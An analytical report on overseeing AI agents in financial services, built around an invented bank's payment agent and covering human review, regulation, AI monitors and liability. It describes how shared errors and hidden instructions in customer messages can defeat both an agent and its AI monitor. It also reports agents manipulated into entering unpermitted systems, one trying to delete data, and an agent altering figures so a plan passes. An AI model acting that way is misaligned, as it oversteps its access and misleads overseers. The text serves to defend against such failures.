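The Santander researchers study a subtler problem, in which nothing breaks down. In a simulation, 200 automated credit components decide on applicants from two groups that are equally creditworthy. One group has "thin files", meaning short credit records, so estimates of its creditworthiness are less certain. The simulation sets the uncertainty at 0.65 for this group and 0.30 for the other. Each component subtracts a penalty for uncertainty before it decides:

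adjusted score = estimated creditworthiness − caution × uncertainty

Two applicants each have an estimated creditworthiness of 0.5, and the cut-off, invented for this example, is 0.3. With caution at 0.3, the applicant with a long record scores 0.41 and the one with a thin file scores 0.305, so both pass. If caution rises to 0.5, their scores fall to 0.35 and 0.175, and only the applicant with the long record passes.

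Each component also faces a local fairness check, which requires the same decision for any two applicants with the same adjusted score. A shared signal about losses on the whole loan portfolio makes all the components more cautious. Over 400 rounds, the gap between the two groups' approval rates grew from 5 percentage points to 41, even though every component passed the local check every time. These figures are averages over 20 runs of the simulation with different random numbers.

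They then added a control that monitored the gap itself. Whenever the gap exceeded 5 points, the control reduced the authority of a tenth of the components and pushed the other components back in proportion to the excess. This held the gap at 5.2 points.

The result is less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers chose the average rate at which caution rises and so built a growing gap into the design. The components are simple formulas with no language model in them. A single formula that penalises uncertainty would also favour people with long records and pass the same check, so the effect does not require a group of agents. The shared signal makes all 200 components move in the same direction, so no bolder lender offsets a cautious one. The control is also unrealistically good, because it detects the true gap immediately. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge most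 of these limits. They present the simulation as an illustration of a mechanism and make no claim about the size of the effect at real banks.

The mechanism is plausible at the invented bank. The payment agent and the affordability score might both count a short account history against a customer, and a rule on fee suspensions might require two years with the bank. Each of the three could pass its own review, yet together they could leave recent immigrants and young adults with worse plans than other customers who are just as able to pay.

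A second simulation tested a measure meant to give earlier warning. It compares the mix of actions that a group of agents takes with the mix the bank expects, and equals 1 if the two are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. For example, if the bank expected 60% six-month plans, 30% twelve-month plans and 10% referrals, but the shares became 40%, 50% and 10%, the measure would fall to about 0.97. In the simulation, it gave a warning a median of 65 steps before forbidden actions became common, compared with 12 steps for a monitor that counted only forbidden actions. But the researchers had designed the behaviour to drift among harmless actions first, which is the kind of change the measure detects.

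This measure could also miss the discrimination in their first simulation. If the agent moved six-month plans from customers with short records to customers with long ones, the overall mix would stay the same. To detect this, the bank would have to compare outcomes between the two groups. If 1,000 of its 10,000 monthly customers had short records, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 3 percentage points in the share who get a given plan, so the bank would usually detect a 5-point gap within a month. But there are only 50 referrals to collections a month, so the bank would need many months of records to tell a real difference in referrals from chance.

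## Whether people can oversee an agent at work

Outcome statistics may take months to reveal a problem, which is too late for a customer whose case is going wrong now. To protect that customer, most rules rely on an employee to notice and correct the agent's mistake. How likely the employee is to succeed depends on when they see the agent's work, how much of it they have to check and what they can compare it with.

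### Approving, watching and reviewing

Three ways of overseeing an agent require different things of the employee. With approval before action, or "human in the loop", the agent proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. The invented bank does this for referrals to collections. With "human on the loop", the agent acts without waiting for approval, but a person watches it and can stop it. In a review afterwards, a person examines finished cases and corrects what she still can.

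| Form | Time | Information | Skill | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Several minutes per action | The customer's message, her accounts and the alternatives | Judging one case on its merits | To refuse or change the action |
| Watching with power to stop | Constant attention and a fast reaction | Live totals, limits and alerts | Telling a fault from a busy day | To stop the agent without asking anyone |
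| Review afterwards | Hours set aside, but no hurry | The full record, including tool calls and later events | Tracing errors to a cause | To reopen cases, compensate customers and have the agent changed |

Only approval before sending can reliably prevent an individual wrong letter. Watching works for faults that show up as a pattern, such as a sudden jump in referrals. If the payment agent's 80,000 monthly steps were spread over 22 eight-hour days, a live feed would show a new step every eight seconds, and nobody could check each one against a customer's accounts. The agent would send about one letter a minute, so if an employee needed a manager's permission to stop it, about 20 more letters would go out during a 20-minute phone call.

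A reviewer who works afterwards has more time and can see what happened next, such as whether the customer missed the first payment on her new plan. Reading a random sample of 300 cases at ten minutes each takes 50 hours. If 7.7% of cases are faulty, the sample would contain about 23 of them, enough to estimate the error rate to within about three percentage points. The other 747 or so customers with faulty cases would get no help unless the reviewers found a common cause and looked for it in cases outside the sample.

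### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must enable the people in charge to:

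- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Under Article 26, the deployer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. A bank that builds its own agent around a supplier's language model would usually be both provider and deployer, with the duties of both.

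In finance, the Act's high-risk list covers systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud. It also covers systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Motor insurance, trading and loans to companies are not on this part of the list. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU amendments that year moved the date to 2 December 2027.

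Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output, though it does require two people to confirm a match from certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. It also does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A bank could give its staff a good screen, a stop button and training on automation bias, and still not know what share of faulty cases they find.

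### How much can employees check?

Suppose an employee at the invented bank needs two minutes to check one step. Checking all 80,000 steps would take about 2,670 hours a month, the work of 18 full-time employees. They would spend much of that time on account searches and follow-up dates. Checking only one consequential action per case, such as the choice of plan, would take about 330 hours, the work of just over two full-time employees.

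Two minutes is a short time to review a repayment plan. If reviewers working at that speed catch 60% of the 770 or so faulty cases, they stop about 460 and let about 310 through. They will also reject some sound plans. If they wrongly reject only 5% of the 9,230 sound cases, that adds another 460 rejections, so about half of their rejections would be wrong. Reviewers may then come to distrust their own judgment when they disagree with the agent.

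With ten minutes per case, reviewers might catch 90% of faulty cases and let only 77 through. The bank would then spend an extra 1,330 hours a month to stop about 230 more faulty cases, nearly six hours each. That much time is easy to justify for a fault that sends a family to a debt collector, but not for one that puts a follow-up call on the wrong day.

The 60% and 90% are assumptions, but the bank can measure the real rate by planting 100 cases with known errors among the ordinary ones and counting how many its reviewers find. If they found 60, the true rate would probably be between 50% and 70%, provided the planted errors were as hard to spot as real ones. The bank would have to stop any planted cases that reviewers missed from reaching customers.

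The catch rate also depends on which part of the case the reviewer checks. If the agent has entered too high a monthly surplus, the plan at step 5 will look affordable. A reviewer who sees only the plan and the agent's summary could study them for an hour without finding anything wrong.

### Experiments on human review

Much of the law assumes that people can oversee these systems. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government, and compared them with research on how people use such tools. He concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect of them. The policies can also make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and let the agency that bought it shift responsibility to the employee overseeing it. Green proposes that agencies first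 justify using an algorithm at all, and then show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

Training may not be enough to prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's recommendations. Half of the doctors were given sound recommendations, and the other half were given recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 85% on diagnostic reasoning and the second 73%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The sample was small and the cases were on paper, but the result raises doubts about a rule that asks overseers to "remain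 aware" of automation bias, especially since most bank employees are likely to get less preparation than these doctors had.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, provides the evidence closest to lending. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some used a system that discriminated, and others used one programmed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Those advised by the fair system showed less gender bias, though their own prejudices still affected their decisions. In later interviews, professionals said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override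 the advice.

The participants do not deserve all the blame for this, because discrimination is a pattern across many applicants, and someone who sees one file at a time may be unable to detect it. The invented bank would do better to assign the check for discrimination to an analyst who has the month's outcomes than to the employee who approves individual referrals.

Reviewers can also miss more errors when rejecting a suggestion takes extra work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions in a labelling task. Participants who also had to correct each error they flagged engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. Similarly, at many firms, approving takes one click while refusing means filling in a form and redoing the work. The study also found that attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age or other demographic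 characteristics did. Sceptics found errors more reliably than enthusiasts, so a bank that staffs its review team with keen early adopters may catch fewer errors.

Reviewers who nearly always see good work may also stop expecting bad work. Users of Anthropic's programming agent, for example, approve the great majority of its permission requests, though most of those requests may deserve approval. Older laboratory work shows the danger more clearly. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

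Reading a customer's file is different from scanning a picture, but if the effect carries over, reviewers will miss a larger share of faulty cases as the agent improves. Suppose the bank improves its agent until only 100 cases a month are faulty, and the share that reviewers miss rises from 40% to 60%. Sixty faulty cases would get through each month instead of 310. Customers would be much better off, but nearly all of the improvement would come from the agent, and the bank would be paying for the same 330 hours of review to catch 40 faulty cases.

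### When reviewers do catch errors

The most encouraging evidence comes from a real workplace. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about possible child neglect see a computer-generated risk score before deciding whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the correct ones. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where overriding the recommendation required a supervisor's approval.

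These employees had heard the caller and could search the county's records, so they had information that did not come from the score. They had also made such decisions before they had the tool. An employee who approves referrals at the bank would be in a similar position if she could see the customer's messages and accounts and had handled hardship cases herself.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat both where people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. Few of these experiments resemble supervising an agent over eight steps. Still, they suggest that the bank should use its employees where they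 know more than the agent, such as when a customer's account of her illness doesn't match her form. Asking them to recheck the arithmetic of the affordability score would probably achieve nothing.

People who oversee an agent also lose the skills that make them useful. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) includes workforce deskilling among the risks the FSB identified. After two years of only approving the agent's plans, an employee will have little recent practice in making one, but the bank needs her to take over if it switches the agent off. The bank could have staff handle a few hundred cases a month without the agent, which would keep them in practice and give the bank results to compare with the agent's.

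### The Financial Stability Board's practices

The FSB published a draft of its sound practices in June 2026 and the final version on 15 October. According to The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026), the FSB warned in the draft that an agent could depart from a firm's intentions without staff knowing or being able to intervene quickly.

The FSB draft lists several forms of oversight and leaves firms to choose among them. It suggests human approval of every decision where accuracy matters more than speed, as with a health insurance claim. For a chatbot that answers routine questions, a person may only need to step in when software detects that a customer is frustrated. For highly autonomous systems, including agents, the draft describes "human-in-command" oversight, in which people decide how much autonomy a system has and set its limits. It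 also counts a customer's right to appeal as a form of oversight.

A "kill switch" in the draft can work in stages, returning a system's work to people gradually rather than all at once. This suits the payment agent. If referrals looked wrong, the bank could first remove the referral tool, then require approval for every plan, and shut the agent down only if that failed. Customers who need their fees suspended would still get help in the meantime.

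For agents that carry out financial transactions, the draft suggests that one or two people approve any transaction above a certain value, or that only a person be able to send the payment. It also suggests that the staff who monitor a system after launch should not be the ones who designed it. If a supplier won't disclose enough about its model, the firm can compensate with closer oversight, at least for a while.

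The draft's most useful suggestion is that firms study the overseers as well as the agent. It recommends investigating cases where people approve everything unchanged, or override the agent so often that something must be wrong with it. At the invented bank, this would mean recording how long each approval took, which files the employee opened and how often she changed the result. A 100% approval rate alone could mean that the agent was always right, but if she approved each result in six seconds without opening any files, she was clearly not checking its work.

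The draft also asks firms to record an agent's intermediate steps and to look for unusual tool use, such as searching more customer records than a task needs. A case study in the final report illustrates why. According to DIGIT, a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. An employee who saw only the agents' finished work might not have noticed either problem.

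The final version is firmer about agents. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FSB now calls for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses and for clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The FSB also dropped its suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" and instead warned that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The practices remain voluntary, and firms can adapt them to their size and risks.

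A trigger is a condition that sends a case to a person. For the payment agent, sensible triggers would include any referral to collections, any mention of bereavement, a third run of the affordability score for the same customer, and a surplus figure that differs from the accounts. The scaffold should check these conditions where it can. If the agent decides which cases are unusual, it may fail to send the ones it has misunderstood. A trigger based on the model's stated confidence has the same weakness.

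Triggers let the bank review fewer cases for longer. The 330 hours needed to spend two minutes on each of 10,000 cases would also allow ten minutes on each of 2,000. If reviewers catch 60% of faulty cases in two minutes and 90% in ten, triggers help them catch more only if the 2,000 selected cases include more than two thirds of all the faulty ones. A random 2,000 would include about a fifth. The bank therefore has to know where its agent goes wrong before it can write good triggers, and it can learn that only by also reviewing some cases that set off no trigger.

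### AI systems that monitor other AI systems

Software could read every step an agent takes, which employees cannot do. The FSB draft describes an "AI-in-the-loop" arrangement in which people respond to alerts from an AI system, and says firms may need it as they use more AI systems. It adds that monitoring may in some cases have to be continuous or done by AI, though the firm and its staff remain accountable. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* presents the draft as a response to how little people can review once a bank runs many agents.

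Some evidence suggests that AI can help people check another AI's work. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to criticise code that another model had written. Human reviewers who used this critic wrote more thorough criticism than reviewers working alone, and reported fewer imaginary faults than the critic did by itself. Code suits this method because reviewers can often confirm a suspected fault by running the program, which they cannot do with a letter to a customer.

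Suppose the bank adds a monitor that flags 80% of the faulty cases and 5% of the sound ones. It would flag about 1,080 cases a month, and reviewing each for ten minutes would take employees 180 hours. If they confirm 90% of the faulty cases it flags, about 215 faulty cases a month would get through. A two-minute check of every case would miss 310 and take almost twice as long.

This calculation assumes that the monitor is equally good at spotting every kind of fault. If the monitor and the agent run on the same language model, a message that misleads one may well mislead the other. Suppose 30% of the faults come from shared misreadings, and the monitor flags none of these. About 380 faulty cases then get through, more than if every case were checked for two minutes without a monitor. With these figures, the monitor loses its advantage once shared misreadings cause more than a sixth of all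 faults.

Buying the monitor from a different supplier is only a partial safeguard, because models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim, Garg and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas two models guessing among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, also found that models used as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves.

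An attacker can also target both the agent and its monitor. If a customer's message contains hidden instructions, they also enter the monitor's context when it reads the message to check the agent's work. Withholding the message from the monitor would prevent this, but the monitor then couldn't check whether the agent had interpreted the message correctly.

The bank can catch some faults with conventional code instead of a second language model. Code that compares the agent's figures with the accounts won't repeat the model's misreadings. The AI monitor is then needed only for checks that depend on understanding language, such as whether a letter promises something the bank's policy doesn't allow.

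Employees should also keep reading a random sample of unflagged cases. If the bank sends them only the monitor's alerts, they will never see the errors the agent and the monitor share, and the bank's records will make the monitor look better than it is. In the example with shared errors, about 340 of the 9,100 unflagged cases would be faulty. A monthly sample of 300 would contain about 11 of them, enough to show the bank that its monitor was missing errors.

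## Who answers for what an agent does

Suppose a faulty case gets past both the monitor and the reviewers. The payment agent recorded a customer's monthly surplus as £800 when her accounts showed £300, and she is now two months behind on a plan she could never afford. No engineer at the bank wrote that figure, no employee saw it, and the company that supplied the language model knows nothing about her. Someone still has to put things right for her and explain the error to the regulator.

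### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Matthias (2004), in *The Responsibility Gap*, argued that for some machines there may be nobody to hold responsible. Applied to the £800, his reasoning is:

1. A person is responsible for an act only if she had control over it and could foresee it.
2. Nobody had control or foresight over the £800, because the model produced it from a context that no one had read, by a process that no one can fully trace.
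3. So nobody is responsible for it.

Matthias wrote about machines that keep learning in use, so their makers can no longer predict what they will do. He thought society would not want to give up such machines and that traditional ways of assigning responsibility could not close the resulting gap in responsibility. His argument still applies to the payment agent because, although its parameters are fixed, its behaviour is hard to predict for other reasons.

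Matthias's argument is weakest on foresight. The bank could know from its own samples that about 7.7% of cases contain an error and that wrong inputs are a common kind, even though nobody could have predicted this figure for this customer. Similarly, we blame a restaurant that stores chicken badly, even though it can't tell which diner will fall ill. The argument is more convincing for failures that nobody had imagined, such as the first time an agent altered a customer's spending figures until a plan passed. Once people in the industry know about such a failure, firms can no longer say that they couldn't have foreseen it.

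Under strict liability, someone must pay for a harm even if they did nothing wrong, as keepers of dangerous animals must. The customer gets her money back, and the bank has a reason to prevent errors because it pays for them. But compensation doesn't identify anyone who should have acted differently, and a large bank may treat it as a running cost.

Other philosophers place the fault earlier, in the decision to deploy the agent. A manager chose to let an unpredictable agent deal with 10,000 people a month when she could have restricted it to drafting letters. On this view, the agent's unpredictability is a reason to blame her. That seems right if she skipped the tests, but less so if she did everything a careful bank would do and the agent failed in a way no one had seen before.

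Responsibility can also come with a role. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a sea captain, who is responsible for his ship's safety and has to answer for a wreck even if a sailor caused it. Holding someone responsible in this way is unfair if they have no real power. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. An employee with 20 seconds to approve each repayment plan would be in that position if the bank blamed her for the £800.

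### When a firm blames its chatbot

Courts and tribunals have had little sympathy for firms that blame their software. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot, he could book at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page linked from that answer, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

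Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal member understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812, including interest and fees.

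The Air Canada decision does not bind other courts, and it doesn't depend on how the chatbot worked, which the airline never explained. A regional court in Kiel, Germany, reached a similar result in the same month. A business information service had wrongly reported that a company was about to be struck off for lack of assets, and argued that its software had made the mistake without human involvement. The court held the service responsible because it had chosen to publish automatically.

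California has since written this principle into law. From January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute whether the system caused the harm, or whether anyone could have foreseen it.

Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and a clear difference in price. The bank's customer would have a harder case, because she would have to show that a figure she never saw led to a plan she accepted, and then calculate what two months of arrears had cost her.

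### Britain's senior managers regime

These cases establish that the firm pays, but a fine on a bank may fall mainly on its shareholders. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to British banks since 2016, therefore assigns responsibilities to individuals before anything goes wrong. Regulators approve each senior manager, and a written statement sets out her responsibilities. Below that level, the bank must certify that staff are fit for any role that could cause significant harm. Approving the launch of a trading algorithm is one such role. The rules list no equivalent role for approving an agent that deals with customers in debt, though the head of the payment team might need certifying as a manager.

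The FCA can act against a senior manager under her duty of responsibility if it shows that:

- the firm broke a regulatory requirement
- she was responsible for the activity in which the breach happened
- she did not take the steps that a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it

An earlier version of the law would have made managers prove they had taken reasonable steps, but Parliament dropped it before it took effect.

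Under this test, the manager's responsibility depends on how she ran the activity beforehand, over which she had a good deal of control. It doesn't matter that she neither chose nor foresaw the £800. If she took every reasonable step and the bank still broke a rule, only the bank answers for it.

The British bank TSB's computer migration gives some idea of what regulators expect. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new system run by a sister company, and many then had trouble using their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised this supplier adequately. The bank had not obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready. An executive who accepts a model maker's account of its own tests without asking what evidence supports it runs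 a similar risk.

### Reasonable steps for the payment agent

No regulator has published a list of reasonable steps for an agent like this one. The table lists steps that might qualify, given the controls available to the bank.

| Step | Evidence the manager would need |
|---|---|
| Decide what the agent may do | A dated approval that gives the limits and her reasons |
| Test it before launch | Results on fresh cases, including the failures and who judged them |
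| Enforce limits outside the model | Records of staff trying, and failing, to make it send an unapproved referral |
| Look for errors in use | Monthly samples, complaints, and the share of planted errors that reviewers caught |
| Control changes | A list of changes to the model, tools and instructions, with the retests |
| Prepare to stop it | The results of a drill in which employees took over the cases |
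| Act on bad news | Minutes that show what she learned, when, and what she did next |

The minutes may matter most, because a regulator should judge her by what she knew or ought to have known at the time. Suppose a sample in September shows 23 faulty cases out of 300, and by December she has done nothing. The agent has mishandled roughly another 2,300 cases, and the minutes make it hard for her to plead ignorance. If, the day after seeing the sample, she had required an employee to approve every plan, the same minutes would help her.

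Reasonable steps don't have to remove every error. If employees used to get 10% of cases wrong, an agent that gets 7.7% wrong may be a sensible choice, provided its errors are no more serious. The bank can make this comparison only if it measured its employees' errors before the agent took over their work.

The FCA's conduct rules require a senior manager who delegates to choose an appropriate person and oversee them effectively, so the manager cannot meet her duty by delegating to the software. She can delegate the running of the agent to the head of the payment team, who then needs enough staff, access and authority to do it.

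### FINRA's supervision rule

American brokers have a comparable duty, with more emphasis on written procedures. FINRA Rule 3110 requires each broker to supervise its people through a system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's rules. The broker must write down its procedures, assign a supervisor to every registered employee, and review transactions and correspondence.

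FINRA reminded brokers in June 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. Its annual oversight report for 2026, published in December 2025, lists risks from agents, including acting without human approval, exceeding the authority their users meant to give them, and taking chains of steps too complicated to trace. FINRA did not create new rules for these risks, but it suggests that brokers consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems, where to keep a human in the loop, and how to record and restrict the agent's actions.

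Rule 3110 governs the supervision of people, so it covers an agent mainly through the employees who use or run it. That works well if the agent drafts trades for one adviser, whose supervisor can review them. If the same agent serves 500 advisers, the broker has to decide whose work it is. A related federal provision lets the SEC discipline someone who fails reasonably to supervise "another person" who breaks the law. If an agent recommends an unsuitable fund by itself, there may be no other person to supervise, and the SEC might have to rely on a different provision or proceed against the firm.

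### Is an agent like an employee?

Because so many rules assume human staff, a firm may want to treat its agents as staff. In its June 2026 draft, the FSB suggested adapting human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), a trade body for large financial firms, objected that firms should instead focus on what supports accountability, traceability and oversight. The FSB dropped the idea from the final version and wrote instead that agents "do not reason like humans", according to The Express Tribune.

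The analogy with employees is useful for identity and access. The draft recommends giving each agent its own identifier, like a staff pass, so the bank can see which agent opened an account and cancel its access when a project ends. Some banks go further and "certify" a reusable agent for work within set boundaries. An agent also needs a named manager, as a new employee does. In *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, Fuller (2026) argues on these grounds for treating agents more like employees, with defined roles, clear boundaries, explicit accountability and regular evaluation, while people remain responsible for the risks. A bank could do all of this without calling the agent an employee.

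The analogy between agents and employees fails for discipline. Employees follow rules partly because they could lose a bonus or a career. A warning to an agent only adds text to its context, which may change its next output but gives it nothing to lose. The bank can correct the system by withdrawing a permission or replacing the model, but neither step works as a deterrent.

Intention is also a problem because some legal rules depend on what a person knew or meant. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whether a trader had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake when its program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. The court looked at what the programmer had known and expected. That was reasonable for a program that followed fixed rules, but no programmer at the bank had any view about entering £800 for this customer.

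Employees also differ from one another. If one of 11 employees misreads the hardship policy, the mistake affects about 900 customers a month, and a colleague may notice. Every copy of the agent runs on the same model and instructions, so a misreading can affect every customer that part of the policy applies to.

Calling agents employees may make people worse at checking them. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), in *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, report a study of more than 1,200 managers. When the researchers described the AI as an employee, managers found 18% fewer errors. They also assigned 9 percentage points less accountability to individuals and 8 points more to the AI. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy adds that describing AI as an employee led to more requests for further review and did not increase AI adoption.

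If the effect carried over to the bank's two-minute reviewers, they would catch about 380 faulty cases a month instead of 460. An experiment with managers may not predict what trained reviewers do, but the bank can avoid the risk at no cost by choosing a different name. According to Fortune (2026), nearly a third of managers in the same research already described AI as a teammate or employee, and more than a fifth listed agents on their company's organisation chart.

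### When several agents share the work

When several agents share responsibility for a check, each may also leave it to the others. Suppose the bank divides its payment cases among three agents, one to read messages, one to run the affordability score and one to write letters, and all three can compare the £800 with the accounts. If a single agent would make this check 90% of the time, but each of the three makes it only 40% of the time, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, so the team is more likely than the single agent to miss the error.

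*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of diffusion of responsibility in software and consulting tasks. Agents in teams checked less than single agents did, and more often ignored or deflected problems. The difference in safety scores between teams and single agents was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for whether each run tested for a problem, discovered it and fixed it.

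Naming one agent as safety lead raised the safety score by 26 percentage points over an ordinary team. When testing, discovery and fixing were held constant, the gain fell to 6 points, so about three quarters of the improvement was associated with increases in those behaviours. Sharing a safety document with the team helped modestly, apparently by making the agents' individual choices more cautious. Combining the document with a lead was the most reliable arrangement. Group chat restored the checking habits seen in single agents in this analysis, but it did not help reliably across the study.

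The analysis supports diffusion of responsibility as the explanation but doesn't quite prove it. Fixing a problem is close to what a safety score measures, so controlling for it would shrink the gap no matter why the agents fixed less.

According to this result, an agent works better when told that it is responsible, even though nobody can hold it responsible. The bank could therefore tell the affordability agent that it is responsible for comparing the surplus with the accounts. The bank would still need a manager to answer for the team, and conventional code to make the same comparison in case the agent doesn't.

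### The supplier has the information

The manager may need facts that only the model's supplier has. The FSB draft notes that banks often cannot see how a supplier trained its model or what it does with their data, yet remain accountable for the results. MSP Advisory, in its response to the draft, objected that the FSB never settles which named person is accountable. Britain's senior managers regime can identify that person but cannot give them access to the supplier's test results.

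According to GFMA, most of the language models that financial firms use come from a few suppliers, which do not give access to their training data, testing methods or validation data. The FSB draft suggests that firms ask suppliers for standard disclosures and advance notice of changes, and negotiate warranties and indemnities. If a firm still knows too little about a model, it can test more, start with low-risk work or decide not to use the model. GFMA replies that firms may lack the bargaining power to get these terms. GFMA has an interest in saying so, because it wants regulators to expect less of its members, but the point is plausible for a small bank that asks a large supplier to change a standard contract.

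Even a good contract may not cover the full loss, because suppliers of business software commonly limit their liability to about a year's fees. In the earlier example, the faulty update wrongly charged every customer £20, which would leave the bank owing £200,000. If the bank pays £120,000 a year for its model, it could recover at most that much under such a limit.

GFMA favours "shared responsibility" arrangements, which divide the work among model makers, the companies that build on their models and the firms that use them. For example, the supplier could test how well the model resists hidden instructions, while the bank tests it on hardship cases. This division is sensible, but it shouldn't affect the customer, who can't know which company was supposed to catch the £800.

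A financial regulator often has no direct power over the model maker, but Britain and the EU can each designate suppliers that are critical to the financial system and supervise them directly. The EU's first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the largest cloud providers but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has also required makers of general-purpose models on the EU market to give documentation to companies that build on them. A bank can learn a model's known limits from this documentation, but not why the model produced a particular figure.

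Courts may hold some suppliers directly liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant is suing Workday, whose software helps employers screen candidates. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the claim proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent in the legal sense, because they had delegated part of their hiring to it. In May 2025 she allowed the age discrimination claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. The reasoning would be harder to apply to a company that supplies only a general language model, since the bank using the model decides what it does and which tools it uses.

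The EU's new product liability rules come closer to strict liability for suppliers. They treat software, including AI, as a product, and make manufacturers pay for harm caused by defects, even without proof of fault. They apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They cover death, injury, damage to property and lost data, but not purely financial loss. If the unaffordable plan cost the customer only money, she would have to claim it from the bank, which would then have to recover what it could from the supplier.

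## Whether rules written for any technology are enough

None of the British duties that make the bank responsible for the £800 mentions AI. The FCA plans no extra regulations for AI and relies on technology-neutral rules, which apply whatever tools a firm uses. Critics doubt that such rules are enough for software that acts by itself.

### The case against new rules

The argument for relying on existing rules runs:

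1. The main duties require firms to deliver good outcomes for customers.
2. A bad outcome is equally bad whatever technology caused it.
3. Detailed rules about a technology soon go out of date.
4. So regulators should apply the existing duties to AI and write no new rules.

The second step is hard to dispute. A repayment plan that leaves a customer without money for food harms her just as much whether an employee or an AI system chose it. A rule for AI alone would also need a definition of AI, and firms would have a reason to build systems that fall just outside it. American guidance on model risk has a similar problem, since its definitions and exclusions leave out both the warning-letter script and the payment agent. A duty to customers covers both without anyone having to classify the software.

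Financial firms mostly agree that rules written for any technology are enough. UK Finance (2025), which represents British banks, argued that "additional regulation and guidance should not be introduced prematurely". In their responses to the Financial Stability Board's draft practices, JPMorgan Chase asked the board to avoid fixed technical requirements, and the Global Financial Markets Association wanted it to focus on accountability, traceability and oversight. Financial firms would bear the cost of new rules, so their agreement is weak evidence that customers don't need them.

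### What the Consumer Duty covers

The FCA's main technology-neutral rule is the Consumer Duty, which has applied since July 2023 to products on sale. To deliver good outcomes, a firm must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. More detailed rules cover product design, price and value, customer understanding, and customer support. Firms must also monitor customers' outcomes, and their boards must review the results at least once a year.

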